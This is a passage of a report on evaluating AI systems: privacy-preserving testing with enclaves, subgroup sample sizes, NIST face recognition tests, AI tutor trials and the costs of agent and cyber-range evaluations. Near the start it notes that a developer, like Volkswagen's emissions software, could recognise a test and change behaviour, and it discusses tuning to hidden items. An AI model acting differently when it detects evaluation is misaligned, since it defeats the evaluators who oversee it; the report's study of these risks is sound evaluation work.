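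Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> what the owner needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

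*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

The first overlap arises because an evaluator may want to inspect a model's weights (the numbers set during training), its design or its training data. The second arises because a company wants assurance that evaluators are keeping to agreed limits. It doesn't need to read the questions for their own sake, but the simplest way to get that assurance is to watch what evaluators send.

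The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI held back their best questions. Bucknall and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 took only the "semi-private" test, because sending the fully private test through the company's interface would have exposed it. Evaluators may want to hide their methods as well as their questions. Volkswagen's engineers knew the US emissions test well enough to write software that recognised it and changed how the car ran. An AI developer may not even need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system.

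Since most testing needs the company's consent, Bucknall and colleagues expect agreements to protect the model more carefully than the test. They also warn that a badly drafted legal duty to give evaluators access could compromise the model's security.

### Contracts, enclaves, cryptography and single-use items

The cheapest remedy is a contract in which the company promises not to record the questions or train on them. It needs no new equipment and works with models of any size. Some developers already offer certain customers a service that retains no data. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outside evaluator could verify such a promise. Trask and colleagues add that even an honest company might accidentally include the questions in later training data. A contract may be enough for questions that the evaluator will soon replace, but it is weak protection for a dataset that took years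 to collect.

The parties could instead give both the model and the test to a neutral intermediary. AITE comes close to this design when a data provider and a developer both submit their material to NIST. This requires no technical advance, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides must trust the intermediary's security and impartiality. A break-in at the intermediary could also expose both the model and the test.

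A secure enclave reduces how much the parties must trust whoever runs the computer. It is a protected area of a machine whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The process that Trask and colleagues describe has several steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
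3. The chip signs a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software in the enclave. Each party compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expects, which it can rebuild from public source code.
4. If the fingerprints match, the company sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections.
5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed output. The parties then shut it down.

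Each side may also hide parts of its own code from the other. The enclave allows this only if the hidden parts use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a live trial of double-blind evaluation in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, which tried to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see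 the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Trask and colleagues, citing a 2023 source, put the extra computing at under 5 per cent. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their part in the work, so labour probably cost more.

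Evaluators who use enclaves still have to trust that the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer will not collude, that the manufacturer has kept its keys safe, and that the software has no serious flaw. In this trial Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators' protection rested on the chip manufacturers and the software checks. Half of the thirty people who signed the technical report work for Google, and others work for OpenMined. A failed attempt by independent experts to break into the system would be stronger evidence than the report. The trial also used a lightweight model. The most capable models need many chips working together, and each chip and the links between them would need the same protection.

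The trial was still a large advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the results will inform voluntary standards.

None of these arrangements by itself ensures that the company sells the same model that the evaluator tested. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could verify which model was tested while revealing only the final result to each side. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identification number as a simpler first step. Outsiders could then match a test to a product without learning how the model works. Without some technical check, though,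 a company could attach the number to a different version.

Purely cryptographic methods would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. For example, a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it ran a stated calculation on a particular model without revealing the model. The schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect only the company, which can still see the whole audit. Other techniques let a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but they multiply the computation required, so they are poorly suited to very large models.

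An evaluator could also use each question only once, accepting that the company will see it. This needs no special hardware and makes later leaks harmless, but the evaluator must buy a new test for every model. At the hypothetical price of $400 an item, a 400-item test would cost $160,000 each time. Scores would also be harder to compare. If two systems each answer about half of 400 questions correctly, each score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. When the questions differ, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a lead of less than about 7 points could easily be luck. One set of questions may also have been harder.

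Single-use items make the most sense where new ones are easy to get. A hospital, for example, takes new X-rays every day and later confirms many of the diagnoses. Questions about future events are also safe from contamination until the events happen.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

As with the NSA's classified benchmarks, outsiders cannot catch mistakes in hidden items. For example, the example model in AITE had an average error of 0.56 on genomics, but its error would have been 0.44 if it had given the opposite answer every time. A result worse than chance might come from the model, a confusing prompt, or a fault in the labels or scoring, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the items.

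Esposito and Zhang answer that an evaluator should hide its live items and publish its procedures. They write next year's validity as what remains of this year's plus whatever the evaluator has renewed:

*B*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *δ*) × *B* + *A*

The rate of decay, *δ*, rises with frontier capability and exposure. Renewal, *A*, rises with investment, access to experts and accountability. Publishing live items speeds up decay by increasing exposure, but disclosing who governs the test, how experts write the items and how staff check for contamination improves renewal by increasing accountability.

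The argument is reasonable, but the equations don't prove it, because Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of each effect. They acknowledge that publishing items may make results easier to reproduce, but their model has no term for the wrong labels that outside readers would find. With such a term, publication could raise or lower validity, depending on how many mislabeled items the test contained.

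Published procedures let outsiders catch some problems. For example, anyone can read NIST's formula for the public safety test and object to its weights. Checking the labels requires actual items, but a modest random sample would help a lot. If NIST released a random 100 of the 10,000 genomics items and independent experts found no errors among them, the experts could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all the labels were wrong. In the depreciation model, releasing 1 per cent of equally useful items lowers *B* by only 1 per cent, unless the sample also helps developers to predict the rest. Someone other than the test's owner should draw the sample, since the owner could pick the items with the most reliable labels.

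If an evaluator releases test items when it retires them, researchers can check them all and recalculate old scores if they find errors. By then, a buyer might already have relied on the original scores. Retired items also help developers prepare for live ones of the same type, so the evaluator has to vary its new items more. NIST's road map provides for a leaderboard and reports but not for the release of retired items.

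Secrecy also limits how much the developer can help. After an audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give much of this help by sharing more about the model, without seeing the test. They accept that evaluators may then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. They would keep tests on national security closed and be more open about others, and they suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators whose work the public cannot inspect.

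Some data will have to stay private even after a test has ended. AITE accepts datasets that their owners do not want distributed, and a hospital that contributed patients' X-rays might never be allowed to publish them. Independent radiologists could still reread a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often they disagreed with the recorded diagnoses.

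## What data shows whether a system works, and for whom?

Someone buying an AI system may want to know how accurate it is on a test, how accurate it is for each subgroup of the people it will affect, and whether using it improves the intended outcome (its efficacy). The hospital in the earlier example can measure accuracy with confirmed diagnoses alone. To measure accuracy by subgroup, it also needs each patient's age, sex and ethnicity, and enough patients in every group. To measure efficacy, it has to compare patients whose doctors use the software with similar patients whose doctors do not.

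### How an average hides a failure

Suppose the hospital tries two products on the X-rays of 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 20 of them aged 85 or over (the figures are invented).

| Patients with pneumonia | Number | Product A finds | Product B finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 85 | 980 | 941 (96%) | 922 (94%) |
| 85 and over | 20 | 9 (45%) | 18 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 940 (94%) |

Product A would rank first on a leaderboard, although it misses more than half of the oldest patients. These patients make up only 2 per cent of the sample, so missing all of them would lower a product's average by just two percentage points.

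The table also shows how little the hospital can learn from 20 patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for product A's 45 per cent runs from about 23 to 68 per cent. The hospital can see that something is wrong because the gap between age groups is so large. It would probably miss a gap of five percentage points, which could still harm many people once thousands of hospitals used the product.

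### How many people a subgroup test needs

Suppose a system makes errors for 10 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another. Evaluators conventionally want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap that does not exist. If the two groups are the same size, the number of people needed in each is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

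Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so *n* is about 683 people in each group, or 1,366 in all.

A simple random sample rarely contains equal groups. If the group with the 15 per cent error rate makes up a share *s* of the population, the total sample has to be:

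*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *s*) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*s*] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

With *s* at 2 per cent, *N* is about 20,300. Only about 406 of those people belong to the minority, and almost all the uncertainty in the estimated gap comes from their results. Testing the other nearly 19,900 people makes the estimate only slightly more precise.

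Some evaluations need even larger samples. If the error is a missed pneumonia, only patients with pneumonia count, so the hospital would need about 203,000 X-rays if one in ten shows the disease. An evaluator who compares ten minority groups with the majority needs about 1,160 people in each group, instead of 683, to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent.

Oversampling, which means including more of a small group than a random sample would, cuts the total from 20,300 to 1,366. But if nobody knows in advance who belongs to the group, an evaluator contacting people at random would have to approach about 34,000 to find the 683 members needed. One hospital might take years to treat that many people. A public body can choose the groups before anyone collects data, recruit hospitals where those groups live, and pay all of them to record diagnoses in the same way. It should use several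 sites for each group, because a faulty scanner at a single hospital could make the system appear to fail on the people who live nearby.

The evaluator also has to weight the results. The raw error rate in the oversampled test is 12.5 per cent, but the rate for the whole population is 10.1 per cent.

### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST could test face recognition on demographic subgroups at a large scale because the US government already held the photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the country. Government records supplied age and sex for all the images, race only for the mugshots, and country of birth for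 the rest.

Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on images they never see. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, a related test on video, instructs developers to sign an agreement, fit their software to a published programming interface, check it with NIST's validation package, encrypt it and provide a download link. Taking part is free and open to developers worldwide. For still images, NIST accepts precompiled libraries, so developers don't have to hand over readable source code. This mostly solves the problem that each side has something to keep secret from the other. Developers may enter the one-to-one matching test every three months, according to Neurotechnology, a biometrics company, so they could still slowly tune their algorithms to the hidden images by watching their scores.

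A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. A score at or above a threshold counts as a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

In the 2019 tests, false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms from China, however, had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had more false positives than men, and children and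 old people had more than middle-aged adults.

Grother and colleagues used one threshold for everyone, as nearly all working systems do. They criticise academic studies that hold the false positive rate constant and compare only false negatives, because this hides the differences in false positives, which are larger. They also found that some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable false positive gap, so the gap was not inherent to the technology.

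A false positive gap matters most when a system searches a large database. In a simple model that treats a search as *N* separate comparisons, each with a false match rate *f*, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If the false match rate for a single comparison, *f*, is one in a million, searching a database of 10,000 people for someone who is not in it has about a 1 per cent chance of producing at least one false match. If *f* is 100 times higher, the chance is about 63 per cent. A difference that seems negligible when checking one traveller against one passport could therefore lead to many false accusations in police searches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search algorithms do not work this way and need their own tests.

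NIST has since renamed the programme and split it into FRTE, which covers identity recognition, and FATE, which covers other kinds of face analysis, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. The demographic results for one-to-one algorithms, last updated in March 2025, give each algorithm's best and worst false positive rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. NIST attributes many false negatives to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera set at the wrong height. False positives occur even in excellent pictures, and one possible cause is training the algorithm on too few faces from a group. An airport could therefore reduce false negatives with better lighting but would probably need a better algorithm to reduce false positives.

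The newest results mostly concern overall accuracy. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) reports the company's announcement that it came first in every mugshot search test, including one with 12 million identities, and cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40 per cent compared with its 2025 entry. Average accuracy could improve by that much without improving at all for a small group. There is more direct evidence on software that estimates age from a photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic gaps were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026.

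The government data NIST used included enough people from small demographic groups, records of who they were, and images that developers had not collected. This let NIST compare every algorithm on the same faces and publish more than 1,200 pages of charts showing the results for each. A university relying on volunteers would have struggled to do the same.

But the people in the photographs did not choose to take part. Visa applicants have to supply a picture, and people under arrest, including those later acquitted, can rarely refuse a mugshot. Seventh Sense's guide to the tests also lists child exploitation videos among the closed datasets. Grother and colleagues note that officials collected the four sets used in 2019 for authorised travel, immigration or law enforcement purposes. This shows that the images were collected lawfully, but not that the people in them agreed to help companies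 improve and sell face recognition. Keeping the images secret protects those people from exposure but does not address the lack of consent.

The defence of using involuntary images is that the tests revealed errors that affect many of the people pictured. That defence is weaker because consenting volunteers could replace some of these images. Each volunteer can be compared with every other, so a group of about 820 would provide more than 330,000 pairs. An algorithm with NIST's overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000 would wrongly match about ten of them. Covering 50 groups would take about 41,000 volunteers. Because each person appears in many pairs, the estimates would be less certain than the number of pairs suggests, and volunteers posing for a study would be a poor substitute for hurried travellers at a border. A government could use volunteers for the basic comparison of groups and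 reserve involuntary images for questions that volunteers cannot answer, after an outside ethics review.

### A medical case

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang et al., 2025) compared chest X-ray models with board-certified radiologists on five datasets from around the world. Models of this kind had already matched specialists in overall accuracy, but those tested missed disease more often in disadvantaged groups, and more often still in some combinations of groups, such as Black women. A hospital that let the software clear patients without a doctor because it was "expert-level" would have to reconsider. Separate results for women and for Black patients would have understated the problem, so an evaluator also needs enough people in the combined groups.

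Such a check is possible only if the dataset records who the patients were. The STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus published in December 2024, ask those who share health data to describe which groups are present or missing, how people were assigned to those groups, and any known biases. They also ask developers and researchers who use the data to report how their systems perform for the relevant groups. A hospital can use this documentation to reject an unsuitable test before paying for it, but testing a system on a missing group still requires data from that group.

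Accurate predictions also have to reach someone who can act on them. Robot Laura, a system that predicts when a hospital patient's condition will worsen, had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in Brazil by 2021. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that an audit for the Inter-American Development Bank found gaps in data protection and in how the system's outputs fitted into existing decision-making. A test on stored records would not have shown whether doctors and nurses responded to the warnings.

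### Three trials of AI tutors

Education has some of the best recent evidence on efficacy, because researchers can randomly assign classes to use an AI tutor and then compare what students learn. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 Arizona pupils in which those who regularly used an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Because regular use was not randomly assigned, the regular users may have been more motivated, and the study cannot show that the tutor caused the difference.

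Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had different results. The effects in the table are for all students whose class received the tutor, including those who ignored it.

| Trial | What the researchers randomised | Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, June | 48 classrooms in 12 schools | Mathematics test after about eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, August | 53 grade groups in 18 schools | District mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |
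| University of Maryland, October | 30 instructors with 2,379 students | Final course grade | −0.37 among sections of the same course; −0.29 overall |

The Sierra Leone trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older (Google & Fab AI, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Teachers of the selected classes built half of their mathematics lessons around Gemini's Guided Learning feature, with two students sharing a device. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used the tutor. The gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google & Fab AI equate it to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations.

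The effect varied widely between students, and those who began with stronger mathematics skills gained more. In a separate analysis by grade, eighth-grade students gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while seventh-grade students lost about 0.08. The seventh-grade loss could be due to chance, since it is small and comes from only 16 classrooms, but the evidence that the two grades responded differently is stronger. A ministry that looked only at the average might buy the tutor for a grade it does not help.

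The comparison classes continued with ordinary lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from those of tablets, pair work and newly structured lessons. The Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported the work. The evaluation was not independent, because Google built the product and helped run and report the trial, though outside scoring and a plan registered in advance provided useful protection against bias.

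Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy practice website, for two school years. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use it during daily remedial sessions. They estimate that a full year of active participation in the second year raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations. Khan "anchors" on this larger estimate in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is useful for judging the effect on students who take part, but a school district deciding what to buy should give more weight to the smaller estimate of 0.06 to 0.08, since some of its students will take part less.

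AI may have contributed little even to the smaller gain, which resembles earlier estimates for Khan Academy without a chatbot. Oreopoulos and Low had records of every message in the second year. Although 96 per cent of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical student wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. When Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, there was no detectable change in how often students used it.

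The money for the study came from the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian government research councils and J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Khan Academy supplied data and advice but, according to its founder, did not design or run it. Of the three trials, this one comes closest to independent evaluation.

The Maryland trial tested a study assistant that the university had developed and was considering for all 40,000 of its students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that students in classes with the assistant got lower grades and participated much less in online course activities. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

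Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused the loss, because only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used it. If only those users were affected, they would have had to lose about 1.9 standard deviations on average to produce the overall loss of 0.29, which is implausible. Access might have changed how instructors taught or how other students behaved. The loss could also be due to chance, since a few strict graders among 15 instructors could noticeably lower the average, and the overall estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning, though it is much better evidence that students may not use a tutor they are given.

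According to Barshay, the university's provost asked for the study before the planned rollout. The provost is also one of its authors, and the paper's acknowledgements name no outside funder. The university published an unwelcome result about a product it owned, which is reassuring about its willingness to report, but it still controlled the study's design.

A trial at other universities had the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations where instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses. The trial mostly measured learning with supervised written exams and did not grade on a curve. Those scores are a better measure of learning than final course grades, which may also reflect homework and each instructor's standards.

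A benchmark could have tested whether each tutor explains fractions correctly or refuses to give away an answer, but it could not have shown that students in Tennessee rarely asked for help or that participation in course activities fell in Maryland. *StudentBench* (2026) comes closer by randomly assigning students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor and measuring how much they learn. It treats AI and human tutoring as equivalent if the difference is reliably within 0.25 standard deviations. The two studies standardise different scores, but that margin is roughly as large as the entire gain in Sierra Leone, so AI and human tutoring could count as equivalent and still differ by an amount that a school would care about.

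Trials are slow compared with AI development. Maryland's assistant used GPT-4o, a model first released in 2024, and Google replaced the model partway through the Sierra Leone trial. A better model might explain more clearly, but it will not help students who never use it. Findings about how people use a system may therefore stay relevant longer than findings about the quality of its answers.

### Missing labels, disputed groups and small languages

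Many datasets do not record the groups that an evaluator wants to compare. Developers sometimes leave out race or sex, hoping to make a system fairer. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, whose organisation audits AI systems, found that biased results persisted after developers had removed such attributes from training data. In one Latin American country, they audited a model that scored 3.9 million children for risk of harm. In practice it detected poverty, and it often scored children who had not been in its training data. Outsiders cannot check this finding because the audit report is unpublished, but income and address are known to act as proxies for deleted attributes. Evaluators need data on these attributes to measure differences between groups, even if the system itself should not use it.

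Guessing people's group from their names or addresses can make a real gap in error rates look smaller. In the earlier example, the error rate is 10 per cent for the majority and 15 per cent for the minority, who make up 2 per cent of people. If a method identifies every member of the minority but also wrongly includes 2 per cent of the majority, about half of the people it labels as minority belong to the majority. The minority's measured error rate then falls from 15 to about 12.5 per cent. This halves the measured gap, which roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so guessing may cost more than asking people directly.

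Privacy law makes it harder to collect the data that shows for whom a system works. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations process data on ethnicity and health only under listed exceptions. The AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, subject to strict safeguards. An evaluator can reduce the risk to privacy by storing group labels separately from other records and releasing only aggregate results. However, an error rate based on five patients may still reveal something about one of them. If the evaluator withholds such results, the report again leaves out the people about whom least is known.

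Categories that make sense in one country may be useless or offensive in another. For the photographs without recorded race, Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a rough substitute. They limited the comparison to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, which made the substitute more reliable but left out people from more mixed populations. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, researchers have broken down delays in public wage payments in India by caste. American racial categories would not show that difference. Evaluators can let people describe themselves and publish the exact question they asked. They will still have to combine some answers to get large enough samples, and the people concerned should have a say in which answers are combined.

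For many languages, suitable test data barely exists. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes a test's technical rigour from its fit with the place where people will use the system. A large, carefully scored English test can still be a poor fit elsewhere when translated well, because its questions concern American schools or British benefits. Writing and labelling new questions takes local experts, such as the Kenyan researchers who annotated test data in Kiswahili for the joint exercise on AI agents. Running the new tests may also cost more, since speakers of these languages pay more for each unit of useful output.

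Errors in the labels can also make a system look worse than it is. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite audits of speech recognition for Indian users in which label quality distorted the results. If 5 per cent of the reference transcripts in one language are wrong, a perfect system will appear to get about 5 per cent of the recordings wrong. A five-point gap between two languages could then come entirely from the transcripts, so the evaluator should have fluent speakers check a sample in each language before attributing the gap to the system.

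## How much computing and model access does a rigorous evaluation need, and who supplies them?

Software that detects pneumonia in X-rays processes each image once, so a hospital can run it on a thousand images for very little money. An AI agent is more expensive to test because it may read files, run commands and correct its own mistakes over hundreds of steps, and the evaluator pays for everything the model reads and writes. The evaluator also needs processors to run a model that anyone can download, or the developer's permission to use any other model.

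### The cost formula

A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. The computing bill for a test of agents is:

cost = tasks × repeats × models × scaffolds × price per rollout

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They paid about $40,000, or $1.84 a rollout. The average rollout used about 115,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

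Suppose a public evaluator sets 300 tasks and runs each one five times on each of ten models with each of three scaffolds. That makes 45,000 rollouts, which cost $90,000 at $2 each, or $9,000 per model. Using one scaffold instead of three would cut the total to $30,000, but a low score might then mean only that the scaffold suited the model badly.

The price per rollout varies enormously. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's records and found that one task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, cost between $0.08 and $32 depending on the model and scaffold. More expensive models are not always much better. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 30 per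 cent at about five times the cost.

The formula leaves out labour. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared software that cut this to hours. The formula also leaves out money spent on faulty tests. After an expensive set of runs, the team discovered that one customer service scaffold had leaked data from the test, and had to discard its results.

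### What repeats and extra tasks buy

An agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Repeats reduce this kind of noise, but they cannot correct for an unlucky choice of tasks. If the evaluator treats its tasks as a random sample of everything it might have asked, the standard error of a model's average score is:

standard error = √[(*b* + *w*/*r*)/*n*]

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *r* is the number of times the agent attempts each one. *b* is the variance in the agent's chance of success from task to task, and *w* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task shrink only the *w* term, while more tasks shrink both terms.

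The table gives 95 per cent margins of error, in percentage points, for an example in which two models each pass about half their tasks, with *b* at 0.15 and *w* at 0.10. Both models attempt the same tasks, and the same ones tend to be hard for both, so the difference between their chances of success has a variance of only 0.02 across tasks.

| Design | Rollouts per model | Margin for one model's score | Margin for the gap between the models |
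|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once each | 300 | ±5.7 | ±5.3 |
| 300 tasks, five times each | 1,500 | ±4.7 | ±2.8 |
| 1,500 tasks, once each | 1,500 | ±2.5 | ±2.4 |

For the same computing bill, adding tasks makes a single score much more precise than repeating existing tasks does. Adding tasks is only slightly better for comparing two models, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores together. Writing 1,200 more tasks at the hypothetical $400 each used earlier would cost $480,000, over five times the computing bill for the whole example. An evaluator that mainly wants to rank systems should therefore usually pay for repeat runs rather than new tasks.

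Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. One agent might always solve the same half of the tasks, while another solves every task half the time. Their average scores would be about the same, but a business could safely give the first agent the tasks it always solves and could never leave the second unsupervised. Ndzomga notes that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so its $40,000 bought breadth but no information about reliability. Running each combination five times would have cost about $200,000.

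### Falling prices, rising bills

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling rapidly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined benchmark results with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten a year on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and software engineering. The software engineering estimate is weak because it rests on 13 price records and is statistically compatible with no fall.

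The cost of running the best model available nevertheless rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models cost less per token but use many more tokens. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the bill rises tenfold. Overall, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or increased. Their trend for the best models is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test, so it is a poor guide to any particular year. If it held, the $90,000 evaluation would cost between $270,000 and $1.6 million a year later.

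More recent prices suggest that longer tasks account for much of the increase. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of one pass through five software and research benchmarks with three frontier models in June 2026. Costs ranged from $64 to $2,270 per pass. Dividing each cost by the number of tasks gives the price per rollout.

| Test | Models | Price per rollout |
|---|---|---|
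| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 2025 | Nine | $1.84 on average |
| SWE-bench Verified, June 2026 | Three | $1.43 to $1.87 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, June 2026 | Three | $1.24 to $4.39 |
| GAIA, June 2026 | Three | $0.74 to $7.91 |
| Commit0, June 2026 | Three | $1.19 to $12.48 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $429 (median) |

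Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that UK AISI built to see whether models can break in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median of 42.6 hours. The newer model succeeded at about 40 per cent of the older model's cost. A misconfiguration gave the models more starting access than UK AISI intended, so the network as designed might have cost more to break into.

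At the median prices, the successful runs of both models together would have cost less than $7,000. Building the range took five months with a security firm, SpecterOps, so computing was probably a small part of the total expense. It would no longer be a small part if an evaluator wanted many such tasks. At $168 a rollout, the worked example would cost $7.6 million, about three quarters of the US testing centre's maximum possible funding for fiscal 2026.

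If the runs are independent, twelve successes in twelve attempts let the evaluator be 95 per cent confident that the model's success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent. More runs on the same network would not show how the model would do against a different one.

### Why a small test budget understates ability

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. An agent that reaches the cap gets a failing mark, even if it would have succeeded with another hour's work. The cap affects long tasks most, because they take more tokens.

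UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 per cent of the tasks in one of its cyber test suites were solved only when agents had a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. The larger figure is several hundred times the average for a run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. An earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

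The token budget can also affect how fast AI appears to be advancing. UK AISI estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models on its cyber tasks, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A government that had tested only at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated both the danger and how fast it was growing.

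Other subjects respond differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 study led from UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models much more inference compute than usual and ran each task five times under each set of conditions.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
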